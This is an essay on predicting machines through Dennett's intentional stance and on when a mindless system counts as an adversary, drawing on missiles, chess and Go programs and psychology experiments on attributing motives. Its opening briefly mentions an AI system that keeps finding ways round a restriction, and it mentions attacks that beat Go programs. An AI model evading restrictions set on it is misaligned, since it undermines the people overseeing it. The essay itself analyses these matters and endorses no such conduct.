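# Treating non-conscious machines as adversaries: prediction, threat assessment and self-defence

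## Three ways of predicting a machine, and what makes it an adversary

People who face a machine that works against them often predict it by asking what it wants. A chess player may do this with a program, a pilot with a guided missile, and an engineer with an AI system that keeps finding ways round a restriction. In the 1970s the American philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone can do this without believing that the machine has an inner life. The habit affects how people judge threats, and it raises the moral question of what they may do to a machine that has no mind to blame.

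An unguided shell cannot change course to follow an aircraft. In the Second World War, an anti-aircraft shell took up to 20 seconds to reach its target, according to *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview about wartime gunnery research (Najafi and Galison, 2003). A pilot who turned during those seconds would be somewhere else when the shell arrived. A heat-seeking missile has a sensor for infrared radiation, which hot engines give off strongly, and it steers towards the source. If the pilot turns left, so does the missile. Nobody thinks the missile has experiences, but "it is after the engine" predicts its next move well, and a pilot with a few seconds to act is unlikely to have a better prediction.

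### The three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguished the intentional stance from two others. Taking the physical stance means predicting a system's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. This works well for the shell, whose path can be calculated from its speed, its angle, gravity and wind. It would work in principle for the missile too, but someone would have to trace the current through every circuit during the flight. Dennett observed that people mostly reserve this stance for computers that have broken down or that don't respond because they aren't plugged in.

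The design stance means predicting a system from what its makers built or trained it to do. Dennett's example in *True Believers* (1981) is an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by glancing at the dial, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The prediction holds only while the clock works as designed. For a clock pumped full of liquid helium, he advises going back to physics. An engineer with the missile's drawings can likewise predict how tightly it will turn and which wavelengths will attract it.

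*True Believers* describes roughly how to predict an object's behaviour from the intentional stance. The predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A pilot using this method would reason that the missile has the information that something hot is ahead and to the left, and that its goal is to reach the hot thing, so it will go left. He needs no drawings for this, but he does need an extra assumption. With the design stance he assumes that the missile works as designed, and with the intentional stance he also assumes that the design is a good one for the goal. Where the design is flawed, the prediction fails, and nothing in the intentional stance would show him the flaw beforehand.

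Decoy flares exploit a hole of this kind. A flare burns at least as hot as engine exhaust, and a simple heat-seeker will often turn after it. This would surprise a pilot who expected the missile to stay on the engine, but not one who took it to be seeking heat. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a paper on intention in AI systems, has a formal test that bears on such cases. An observer fixes some outcome from outside and watches whether the system changes its behaviour; if it does, the system intended that outcome. A flare is a similar but much cruder experiment, because it puts a heat source away from the engine and lets the pilot see which of them the missile follows. The paper concedes that its test may ascribe intent, in this sense, to a very broad range of systems.

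Somebody had to know how the sensor worked to invent the flare, so in this case the design stance corrected the intentional one. Dennett would not have objected, because he thought a person could switch stances at will. He assigned the intentional stance to the machine's opponent, the design stance to its redesigner and the physical stance to its repairman.

Whether any of this is anthropomorphism depends on how broadly the word is defined. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as attributing human-like properties, including intentions and agency, to non-human things. By that definition, the intentional stance is at least very close to anthropomorphism. Dennett conceded that the stance was "a sort of anthropomorphizing", but he thought it conceptually innocent because it attributes only rationality, perception and action, not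 human feelings and foibles. A narrower definition covers only the attribution of specifically human traits to non-human things, which would exclude "the missile is after the engine" but include "the missile hates pilots". These two descriptions also lead to different predictions. If the pilot ejects, a missile that hated pilots would follow the parachute, whereas one seeking heat would keep following the aircraft.

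Dennett wrote in 1971 that people treat chess computers as intentional systems whether or not the computers are conscious, and that they would make the same predictions if they spoke of an "information-store" instead of beliefs. Ten years later he went further and argued that any system whose behaviour the strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense. Freire and colleagues describe the stance as a pragmatic strategy with no metaphysical implication, which fits the earlier paper better than the later one. But even the stronger thesis is about belief, and a system could meet Dennett's standard for believing without feeling anything. To call a system non-conscious is to say that it has no subjective experience, which leaves open how capable or adaptive it is.

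Writers on AI have made the same distinction. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition of agency that it calls functional rather than phenomenal, because it concerns what a system does and leaves open what, if anything, the system experiences. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the example of a person chased by a heat-seeking missile, who would probably not exclaim "I'm not worried, because machines can't have goals!" Here "goal" refers only to the missile's behaviour.

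### Adversary and hazard

The missile and the shell can do equal damage, but only the missile adjusts to the pilot's response. A hazard is a source of harm that does not adjust to what the defender does, such as a flood or a fired shell. An adversary is a system whose behaviour tends towards an outcome that harms the defender and adjusts to the defender's countermeasures, whether or not it has a mind.

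The distinction goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). He spent part of the Second World War designing a device to predict where enemy aircraft would fly. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he contrasted two devils. The Manichaean devil plays to win, so he keeps his policy secret, bluffs, and changes the policy when he sees that someone has begun to work it out. The Augustinian devil is nature, or really human ignorance of it. He may be very hard to understand, but once understood he does not change his ways to confuse anyone.

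Wiener thought this made a practical difference to the people on the other side. A physicist has plenty of time and can recover from mistakes, so his work depends on his best moments. A chess player's results depend more on his worst moments, because an alert opponent will take advantage of any mistake. Similarly, a defence that works against a hazard will keep working if conditions stay the same, but an adversary may respond to a successful defence by finding a way around it.

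The definition of an adversary leaves out the "refined malice" that Wiener also gave his Manichaean devil, because his account of tactics depends only on the opponent changing policy. The pilot cannot shake off the missile by turning, even though the missile has no malice.

The missile differs from a flood because it turns back towards the pilot each time he moves. Floodwater also changes course when it meets a wall of sandbags, but it follows the slope of the ground and won't turn towards a household that has moved uphill. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) describes the missile's mechanism as negative feedback, in which a device uses signals from the goal to reduce its error. The paper calls a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", but not a gun, since a gun works just as well when someone fires it at random. This definition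 of purpose does not depend on whether the torpedo feels anything.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that a definition of purpose based only on outward behaviour would count almost anything as purposeful, such as a clock that runs for years and stops at midnight on New Year's Eve, or a brick that falls off a building and kills someone. According to Najafi and Galison, Wiener and a colleague accepted that one of Taylor's examples, a roulette wheel with a lead weight on its rim, was purposeful, but answered that such a wheel is passive while guided missiles are active. This reply is not very satisfying, because the definition would still count the falling brick as purposeful.

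Much later, AI researchers Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a better one in *Discovering Agents*. Under their test, something is an agent if it would have behaved differently had its actions led to different results. They give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow effectively, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider. Taylor's brick is not an agent either, because it would have fallen on the same spot even if the victim had crossed the road.

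However, the definition is strict, and the missile may not meet it either. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater someone has rewired so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. The same reasoning applies to a simple heat-seeking missile, which keeps chasing flares until its makers learn about the problem and build a seeker that can tell a flare from an engine.

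So there are two kinds of adjustment, and Wiener also distinguished feedback that regulates particular movements from feedback that alters "whole policies of behavior". The missile corrects its own movements, but only the missile and its makers together correct its policy. Both count as adjusting to countermeasures under the definition of an adversary, which is looser than Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, but they matter to the defender over different lengths of time. A pilot being chased has to worry about the missile's steering, while an air force buying flares for the next ten years has to worry about the people who design the seekers.

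The same object can therefore be an adversary with respect to turning and a hazard with respect to flares. Whether something is an adversary also depends on where the observer draws the boundary of the system. A shell in flight is a hazard, but the shell and a crew who correct their aim after a miss together form an adversary.

Calling something an adversary does not settle which stance to use in predicting it. *True Believers* describes an electrician who told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. The electrician was using the intentional stance, and it helped to protect a water pump. Lightning is still a hazard rather than an adversary, because the same trick will keep working on it. An engineer with the right drawings, meanwhile, can handle an adversary entirely from the design stance.

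### Three claims that are easy to run together

The descriptive claim is that people attribute goals or desires to systems that work against them, even simple ones, to explain their behaviour. This is called motive attribution. The predictive claim is that motive attribution helps people foresee what those systems will do and counter it. The normative claim is that defence against such systems can be justified even though they have no mind.

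Dennett made the descriptive claim and much of the predictive one together. "Do people actually use this strategy? Yes, all the time", he wrote, adding that it works on people, on most other mammals most of the time, and on some artifacts. He supported this with good examples, but the two claims need different evidence. Experiments can show how often people ascribe motives and to what. Showing that ascribing motives helps requires a comparison in which people who reason from motives forecast or defend better than people who reason some other way. No experiment can settle the normative claim, because it depends on what people owe one another and what they owe, if anything, to machines.

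The descriptive claim could be true by itself. Freire and colleagues recount an argument by Justin Barrett, who studies the cognitive origins of religion, that humans detect agents too readily because mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator may be fatal. If Barrett is right, evolution could have left people with a habit that misleads them most of the time and doesn't help them predict what a machine will do. The habit wouldn't justify any action either. Feeling persecuted by a neighbour's car alarm doesn't give someone the right to smash the car. If the right to self-defence depended on the attacker's guilt, as some moral theories hold, nobody would have that right against a mindless thing, however people talked about it.

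Suppose instead that everyone naturally saw machines only as mechanisms. The descriptive claim would be false, but the predictive claim could still be true, because a pilot who taught himself to ask what a missile was trying to do might dodge it better than his colleagues. Dennett allowed that anyone may refuse the intentional stance towards a chess computer "and accept its checkmates", so the method is available whether or not people use it. But being able to predict what something will do doesn't give anyone permission to harm it. A burglar who can predict exactly what a guard dog will do has no more right to hurt it than one who can't.

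The normative claim can also stand alone. Picture a ship whose gun tracks an incoming missile by radar and fires at the point where the arithmetic puts it. Nobody on board has thought about what the missile wants, and it would not improve their aim if they did. If they may shoot the missile down to save their lives, that permission does not come from psychology or from forecasting technique. (Prediction does come back in when they apply it. Defensive force has to be necessary, meaning no more than the situation needs, and a crew that badly misjudges where the missile is going may fire when it had no need to.)

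Researchers disagree about whether any current AI system is conscious. Freire and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, and 25% that they would exist by 2034. The descriptive and predictive claims do not depend on whether a system is conscious, because people can ascribe motives to it, and predict it well or badly by doing so, whether or not it feels anything.

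## The chess computer as an opponent that wants to win

Dennett's main example in 1971 was a person playing chess against a computer. Chess is a good test of the predictive claim because a player has to guess the machine's next move, soon finds out whether the guess was right, and will probably lose if too many guesses are wrong. Dennett argued that the physical and design stances are no use to this player, which leaves the intentional stance.

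### Predicting the next move

The physical stance is as impractical here as it was for the missile because, as Dennett pointed out, a computer has too many variables for any person to calculate. From the design stance, someone who knows the program can predict its moves by carrying out its instructions by hand. But this means doing all of the computer's calculations, and Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way.

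The player can still ask what the best move would be, given the rules and goals of chess, and expect the computer to make it. As with the missile, this assumes that the computer is well designed. The prediction also depends on what information the computer has. It will have the positions of the pieces, but it might also have information about the player, for example that he can't see four moves ahead or that he has a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. The best move against him may differ from the best move against somebody else.

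Dennett called a player's predictions of the computer's moves "very precarious". The player may be wrong about the computer's goals or information, the position may have no single best move, or the player may be worse than the computer at finding it. The last problem is serious when the machine is much stronger, because a player who could always work out what it would do would be as strong as the machine.

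A weaker player can still make less specific predictions. In *True Believers*, Dennett pointed out that nobody can predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, but someone who knows the trader may be very confident that he won't buy utilities today. A beginner may have no idea which move the computer will make but still be fairly sure that it won't give away its queen for nothing.

The intentional stance works best for predicting forced moves, where one move is clearly better than the rest (usually because it is the least bad). In most positions, Dennett wrote, there are many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen that have any merit. A player who takes the intentional stance can narrow the options to those few, but often can't tell which one the computer will choose. When a move is forced, the player can predict it without knowing anything about the computer's style, because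 any competent opponent would make the same move.

### The odds that an opponent has a goal

So far the player has assumed that the machine is trying to win. He could also treat this as a hypothesis and ask how strongly the moves support it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, worked out a formal way of doing this. They call a system a device if the observer describes it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by a goal that it pursues. (They leave out the design stance.) The observer then compares the two descriptions using Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is:

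odds after a move = odds before it × (probability of the move if goal-directed ÷ probability of the move if not)

Suppose a position has 30 legal moves and a goal-directed player finds a forced move with probability 0.9. The rival hypothesis is that the machine picks moves at random, so it makes any particular move with probability 1/30. The table shows how three kinds of move would change the odds.

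| What the machine does | Probability if goal-directed | Probability if random | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes the forced move | 0.9 | 1/30 | 27 |
| Makes one of six equally good moves | 0.15 | 1/30 | 4.5 |
| Makes one particular bad move when another move was forced | 0.0034 | 1/30 | about 0.1 |

If an observer starts out thinking that the odds are 1,000 to 1 against a goal, three forced moves are enough to change his mind. Each one multiplies the odds in favour by 27, so three multiply them by 19,683 and bring them to about 20 to 1 in favour. A blunder divides the odds by about ten, which isn't enough to cancel even one forced move.

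But a random mover is a very weak rival hypothesis. Many forced moves in chess are recaptures, and a machine that took a piece whenever it could would make most of those too. If that rule also gives the forced move a probability of 0.9, seeing the move doesn't change the odds. A better test is a position where the goal and the rule lead to different moves. In 1981 Dennett described a computer that won't take a knight because doing so would eventually lead to the loss of a rook. If a goal-directed player would decline the knight nine times out of ten, and the capturing rule only one time in ten, then seeing the computer decline it multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by nine.

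Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons and made mistakes at some rate. Under the device hypotheses, it followed a rule that chose a direction based only on what was in the next square and which way it had last moved. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the method favoured the agent description by roughly 940 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the method strongly favoured the device description.

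A clumsy route could still be strong evidence of a goal. In one run the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, yet the odds in favour of an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach and the simple rules explained the journey badly. But the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" explained the path of a triangle that followed the walls much better than the goal it at first seemed to have, which was to avoid them.

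In another run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Orseau and colleagues' method favoured the device description if the triangle could have only one goal, but strongly favoured the agent description once it allowed occasional changes of goal. Allowing such changes could easily become a way of explaining anything. Dennett raised the same worry about the lectern in his lecture room, which someone could describe as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He answered that everyone already knew the lectern would stay put, so the description added no predictive power. Orseau and colleagues' method deals with the problem because a hypothesis that allows many changes of goal has to spread its probability over many possible paths, so it gives less to the path that the triangle actually takes.

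An experimenter chose the triangle's path in every run, so the triangle had no goals of its own. The odds indicated which description fitted best.

In chess too, moves alone can't show whether a machine reasons about how to win. Suppose a machine did no such reasoning and simply looked up each move in an enormous table listing what a strong program would play in every position. It would make the same moves as the program, including the same mistakes, so no number of games would change an observer's odds on which of the two he was watching. High odds in favour of "goal-directed" therefore support a description of the machine's play, but they aren't odds that it has a mind.

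An observer can still prefer one description because it is simpler. In one version of Orseau and colleagues' method, a device's starting weight halves with every extra bit in its description. Picking out one of 30 moves takes about 4.9 bits, so each entry in a lookup table divides the table's starting weight by 30. Suppose someone writes the table after the game by copying down the machine's moves. The table then gives each move a probability of 1, which is 30 times the probability under the random hypothesis, but this gain exactly cancels the reduction in starting weight from the entry. Describing the goal of winning at chess also takes bits, but they reduce the starting weight only once, and every forced move afterwards favours that description by a factor of 27.

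Orseau and colleagues give a real example from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo contained a network that could play at a high level without looking ahead, just by reacting to the position on the board. A full mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. For a thermostat, the two kinds of description are about equally simple, so it is a borderline case.

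This preference for goals is limited, because someone could write a device program that works out the best move for a given goal and then makes it. If the observer measures simplicity only by length, describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of that program. Orseau and colleagues consider other measures, including one that takes account of running time and one that depends on the observer's own knowledge and computing power. Whether a system is classed as an agent or a device therefore depends partly on the observer.

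The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a different restriction in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He thought people should use words like "belief" and "want" only when they unify episodes that otherwise have little in common. A chess computer might give up a pawn in one position and refuse a free knight in another, and saying that it wants to win connects the two choices. A thermostat does so few things that a desire would have hardly anything to connect. Bennett thought this condition would have kept Dennett from extending the intentional stance as far as thermostats.

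### A meaningless move and a losing strategy

Assuming that the machine is well designed can mislead a player when it malfunctions. In 1997, Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. On the 44th move of game 1, Deep Blue made a pointless move, which a member of its team later attributed to a software fault. According to a famous story, Kasparov took the move as a sign of deep thinking.

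This would have been a reasonable mistake. Suppose that one in 20 of a machine's moves is good for reasons its opponent can't see, and one in 100 is an error. When a move baffles the opponent, the odds are five to one that it is good. He should suspect a hidden purpose, though he will be wrong one time in six. Dennett had described the same habit in how people treat one another. When someone acts unexpectedly, observers usually revise their ideas about what he knows or wants before they question whether he is rational.

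It is much less certain that the move affected Kasparov's play in game 2. The team member's explanation is evidence about the program, but not about how Kasparov interpreted the move or whether he was still thinking about it in the next game. Someone might also play badly against a strong machine for many other reasons. The story is better used to illustrate how the error can happen than as evidence that it harmed his play.

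Software faults also complicate Dennett's account of the stances. He wrote in 1971 that only the physical stance can predict malfunctions, and this is right for a loose wire. But a computer with a faulty program may be carrying out its instructions perfectly. Someone using the design stance could then predict the pointless move by following those instructions line by line, but would miss it by relying on what the programmers had meant the program to do.

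From 2022 onwards, researchers beat Go programs of superhuman strength using strategies that no rational opponent would fall for. A player who trusts the intentional stance may overlook such weaknesses, because he never tries a trap that a good player would see through. This is the opposite of the error in the Kasparov story, where a player credits a machine with a strength it doesn't have. To find the trap, a player has to study how the particular program plays instead of assuming that it plays as a good player would.

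Using Bayes' rule would not have alerted him to the weakness. If a program wins nearly all its ordinary games, the rule will correctly give overwhelming odds in favour of "it is trying to win". The 0.9 in the calculation allows for mistakes, but it measures how often the machine goes wrong, not in which positions. That matters little if positions come up more or less by chance, but a great deal if the opponent can choose them, because he can return to the same weak spot in every game. Wiener's remark that a chess player's results depend on his worst moments applies to the program too.

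People have since tried to repair Go programs. A repair may fix one weakness, but the intentional stance is no more useful for predicting the next one than it was for predicting the first, so the repaired program has to be tested all over again.

### Is rationality the right assumption?

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, Stich (2011) argued that the assumption of rationality fails even for people. A perfectly rational system would believe everything that followed from its beliefs and would never contradict itself, but people forget things and make mistakes in arithmetic. If having beliefs means being rational in this ideal sense, Stich argued, we cannot coherently describe a man who has miscalculated his bank balance.

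Stich also thought Dennett was wrong about how people react to surprises. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Psychologists often study errors like this. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich wrote that much of what they had found "would appall Aristotle", who thought of man as a rational animal.

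Stich found two different replies in Dennett's writings. According to the one he called the hard line, ordinary talk of beliefs stops making sense when someone is irrational, and observers have to fall back on the design stance. Dennett argued in its support that natural selection should have given creatures mostly true beliefs and sensible ways of reasoning. Stich answered that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every food that looks similar will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it may live longer than a more careful reasoner. Similarly, a game program that developers select for winning has to handle the positions its usual opponents produce, and it can do that very well while misjudging positions that almost never come up.

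The other reply, which Stich called the soft line, allows for imperfect systems. An observer starts by assuming perfect rationality, then corrects for the particular failings of the person or machine. Dennett never fully committed to this. He once compared building a permitted level of error into the theory of belief to adding a rule that a chess game is still legal if it contains only a limited number of illegal moves. But he also granted that people don't predict their neighbours by pure reason and that they learn from experience what others tend to get wrong. He insisted only that this knowledge is added to a framework of rationality.

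In one of Dennett's chess examples, which Stich quotes in a footnote, a spectator predicts that a player will forget about a knight once his opponent moves the queen. Dennett regarded this as a loose generalisation about human weakness. He thought that making it rigorous would turn it into a prediction from the design stance or the physical stance.

For a chess player, the soft line seems to be the better reply, and the 0.9 in the odds calculation is a very simple version of it. The assumption of rationality can't supply that number. Somebody has to get it by watching the machine play, which supports Stich's view that much of the useful knowledge concerns the particular opponent. Dennett is also partly right, because nobody can recognise a move as a mistake without some idea of what a good move would have been.

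Stich's theory is that people understand others by imagining themselves in the same situation, so they measure others against themselves rather than an ideal. They easily understand mistakes they can imagine making, but look for hidden beliefs or motives when a mistake is unfamiliar. This fits the lemonade stand example, and it would also explain the Kasparov story, because a strong human player wouldn't expect to make a move for no reason. If Stich is right, people should find a machine hardest to predict when its mistakes are unlike their own.

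He also complained that nobody knows what it means to say that a creature ought to have a certain belief or desire. For example, it is unclear whether a frog ought to believe that there is a fly to its right or only that there is some food there. Chess largely avoids this problem because the rules define winning. The complaint has more force against attempts to predict a machine whose goal nobody has written down.

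### Observers who don't need the intentional stance

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different objection, which Dennett recounts in *True Believers*. Suppose Martians arrive who are so good at physics that human beings are as simple to them as thermostats are to clever engineers. They can predict the closing value of the Dow Jones index days in advance by tracking particles, without considering what anyone believes or wants. People would then seem to have beliefs, and a chess computer would seem to want to win, only to observers who weren't clever enough to do the physics.

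Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. The Martians can predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move on the telephone when he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see this has missed a pattern, even though all his predictions come true. A forced move in chess involves a similar pattern. Two chess computers with different circuits and programs will both make it, and someone who calculated the currents in each machine separately might never notice why both made the same move.

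Dennett then imagined a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. A woman answers the telephone, and her words make it clear that her husband is on his way home with his boss and will buy a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within the hour a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating the whole journey, including how the car slows down at a crossroads and avoids a collision. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian. Dennett admitted that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes against a human is already treating that human as someone with beliefs and a desire to win. He took this to show that intelligent beings can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and those they communicate with.

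The reply makes a good case that the patterns are real, but a less convincing one that anything showing such a pattern has beliefs. Nozick could accept the patterns and still ask why they should amount to believing. But the predictive claim requires only that a human player can't do the Martian's calculations before his clock runs out.

Dennett disagrees with Orseau and colleagues about how much depends on the observer. He held that the success or failure of the intentional stance is an objective fact, and he wanted to discourage the idea that something could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. Orseau and colleagues describe their probability as subjective, so two observers who start with different assumptions can watch the same game and reach different probabilities. The observers could still settle which of them predicts the machine better by writing down their guesses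 before each move.

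## Experiments on people who face shapes, chance and computer opponents

Since 1944, psychologists have tested something close to the descriptive claim by asking people to describe moving shapes, guess whether a bad offer came from a person, and play games against computers.

### Triangles that fight

*An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) used a film about two and a half minutes long. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and shuts like a door. Heider and Simmel made the film by sliding cardboard shapes a short distance across a lit glass plate between exposures.

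They showed it to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to "write down what happened in the picture". One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, although near the end she called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living things, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story. All 33 reported that the triangles fight and that the large one chases the other two shapes. In one account, a man is expecting a girl, who arrives with another man. The two men fight, the couple escape, and the first man is too angry to open his own door, so he smashes up the room.

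Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 women to treat the shapes as people, then asked them questions. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered, a bully or something similar, and half said that two men were fighting over a woman. But by asking "Why did the two triangles fight?", Heider and Simmel had already told them that there was a fight. The first group's responses are better evidence that people attribute motives to shapes, because nobody had suggested to that group that there was a fight or that the shapes were people.

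A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories had much less in common. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner awaiting execution, and in another, it was a father arguing with his wife about their child. Viewers tended to see whichever shape moved first as the cause of what followed, so a blow from the large triangle became a blow from the small one when the film ran in reverse.

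The chase was more ambiguous. In the reversed film, the small triangle and the disc move behind the large triangle. Four viewers said the two were chasing it, and five said it was leading them, for example to show them a house it wanted to rent out. Heider and Simmel compared this to seeing two animals run in single file through high grass. A dog behind a rabbit is chasing it, but a small rabbit behind a big one is following it. The movement is the same in both cases, so the observer has to infer the motive from something else.

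The study is good evidence that people readily describe simple moving things in terms of motives, but weaker evidence about what they believe. Heider and Simmel used words like "chases" and "fight" in their own list of scenes because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow, and some of the students may have written "he" and "she" for the same reason. Heider and Simmel also thought of the scenes as fights and chases when they made the film, and they had no comparison film of aimless movement, so the figure of 33 out of 34 doesn't show how often people see motives in moving things generally. Many researchers nevertheless kept using the original film for decades, according to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, a follow-up made 75 years later.

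The students also didn't have to predict anything, and the triangle couldn't hurt them. Heider and Simmel deliberately did not consider whether viewers' judgements were correct, and they wrote that their experiments could not show what mental processes produced those judgements.

### Bad offers and lost bets

Psychologist Carey Morewedge studied what happens when people lose money. Some of his experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player receives a sum of money and proposes how to divide it with another. The second player can accept or refuse, and if they refuse, neither gets anything. Frith and Singer (2008) report in *The role of social cognition in decision making* that most people refuse offers of less than a third of the total.

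In *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency*, Morewedge (2009) had participants judge whether their partners in this game were humans or computers. They more often thought a partner was human after an unusually bad offer than after an unusually good one. This could be a sensible inference, because a human, unlike a computer, can spend the money they keep. But the same pattern appeared when the human partners had no financial stake in the game.

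In two further experiments, participants took gambles whose outcomes another, impartial participant might have influenced. They were most likely to infer that this person had influenced the outcome when they lost, even though Morewedge had told them that winning and losing were equally likely. According to *When Bad Things Happen*, a Carnegie Mellon University article about the research, this held whether or not they had expected to lose.

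The gambles are better evidence of a bias than the offers. By the odds rule from the chess example, a bad offer should raise the odds that the partner is human if humans make such offers more often than computers do. Participants may have believed this even about humans with nothing to gain, since people can be spiteful. In the gambles, an impartial person has no reason to prefer that somebody loses, so a loss should be no stronger a sign of interference than a win. Participants could still defend their answers by saying they doubted the person's impartiality, but they would have needed a reason for that doubt.

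These results bear only indirectly on machines. Players in the ultimatum game who received a bad offer tended to conclude that their partner wasn't a machine. They were explaining the harm by inferring a person, not ascribing a motive to something they knew to be a computer. In the university's article, Morewedge said that people who lose an important file "seem prone to believe that their computer is out to get them". That would directly support the descriptive claim, but he was extrapolating from experiments about hidden people.

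Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, found that six-month-olds attributed agency to a mechanical claw that caused a bad outcome but not to one that caused a good outcome. Control experiments suggested that the bad outcome, rather than how the claw looked or moved, explained the difference. Six-month-olds can't have learned this habit from adults complaining about computers. But they presumably didn't know that the claw was only a machine, so the result can't show whether knowing this would have made a difference.

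People can be suspicious even when nothing harmful has happened. Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) had a human or a robot offer people either a cookie alone or a cookie and two dollars. People suspected hidden drawbacks when the offer included the money. This is compatible with Morewedge's results, because someone who suspects a catch in a generous offer expects some harm from it. But experimenters can't assume that a generous offer raises no questions about motives.

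### The worst of several motives

People may also be biased about which motive they ascribe. Walmsley and O'Madagain (2020), in *The worst-motive fallacy*, tested this with short stories about characters who had one good and one bad reason for the same action. In one story, a politician plans to hire a computer engineer both because he has lost his job and needs the money and because she wants him to send her opponent's supporters to vote on the wrong day. The engineer refuses to mislead voters. She can still hire him for honest work or hire a hacker who will mislead them. Participants predicted her choice, rated each motive from −10 (very bad) to +10 (very good), and said which option they would prefer themselves.

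The first experiment had 323 usable responses to four stories. The worse participants rated the bad motive compared with the good one, the more likely they were to expect the character to act on it. Participants also expected the characters to behave worse than they themselves would.

For the second experiment, Walmsley and O'Madagain registered their plan in advance, added eight new stories and collected 1,657 responses. They excluded 41%, mostly because people had failed attention checks or taken the test more than once, which left 967. With all twelve stories combined, the main effect did not appear. It appeared among the 332 people who read one of the original four stories, but not among the 635 who read a new one. The experiment replicated the other finding, that people expect others to behave worse than they would themselves.

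Walmsley and O'Madagain think the balance of motives in the new stories could have hidden a bias towards the worst motive. People tend to expect a character to act on whichever motive is further from neutral. The bad motives were more extreme than the good ones in the original stories (8.2 points from neutral compared with 7.45), but less extreme in the new stories (5.63 compared with 7.38).

They may be right, but they made this comparison after seeing the results, and their statistical model was already supposed to allow for extremeness. If the model can separate badness from extremeness in the first four stories, it should be able to do it in the other eight. They conclude that the failure "does not cast doubt on the finding", but it is a reason for some doubt.

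The participants also may not have been making a mistake. One of the original characters wants to go into town both to buy his neighbour a present and to beat up and rob a pensioner. His car breaks down, so he has to choose between a bus that goes to the shops and a train that goes to the pensioner. His willingness to consider the robbery at all is evidence about his character, which gives readers a reason to expect him to take the train. Walmsley and O'Madagain reply that every character has both motives, and that the bias lies in assuming the bad one is the main one. That reply is more convincing for the girl in another story, who wants to please her mother and embarrass a friend with the same dress.

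All the characters in these stories are human. If the bias exists and extends to machines, it would matter much more for a machine whose behaviour has several plausible explanations than for a heat-seeking missile, because observers might settle on the most sinister explanation.

### The price of a false alarm

Barrett's argument about the bush and the predator offers an evolutionary reason for these habits, and a simple inequality makes it more precise. Suppose that something rustles and the probability that an agent caused it is *p*. Assuming that there is an agent when there isn't one costs *F*, the cost of a false alarm. Assuming that there is no agent when there is one costs *M*, the cost of a miss. If correct guesses cost nothing, the average cost of assuming an agent is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the average cost of assuming none is *p* × *M*. The first is smaller when:

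*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, it is better to assume an agent is present whenever the probability is above 1 in 100. Suppose that predators cause 2% of rustles, or 20 in every 1,000. An animal that always runs away makes 980 mistakes, which do 980 units of harm in total. This is less than the 1,980 units suffered by an animal that never runs, even though that animal makes only 20 mistakes.

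Walmsley and O'Madagain apply the same reasoning to motives. Someone who is too suspicious will miss some chances to cooperate, but that could do less harm than trusting a malicious partner. Natural selection might therefore favour people who think too badly of others.

However, the inequality is about what to do, not what to believe. An animal could correctly judge that the rustle was probably the wind and run away anyway, just as people buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down. To explain why people see agents that aren't there, the account needs another assumption, for example that evolution could more easily produce a creature that too often believes a predator is near than one that weighs small risks correctly.

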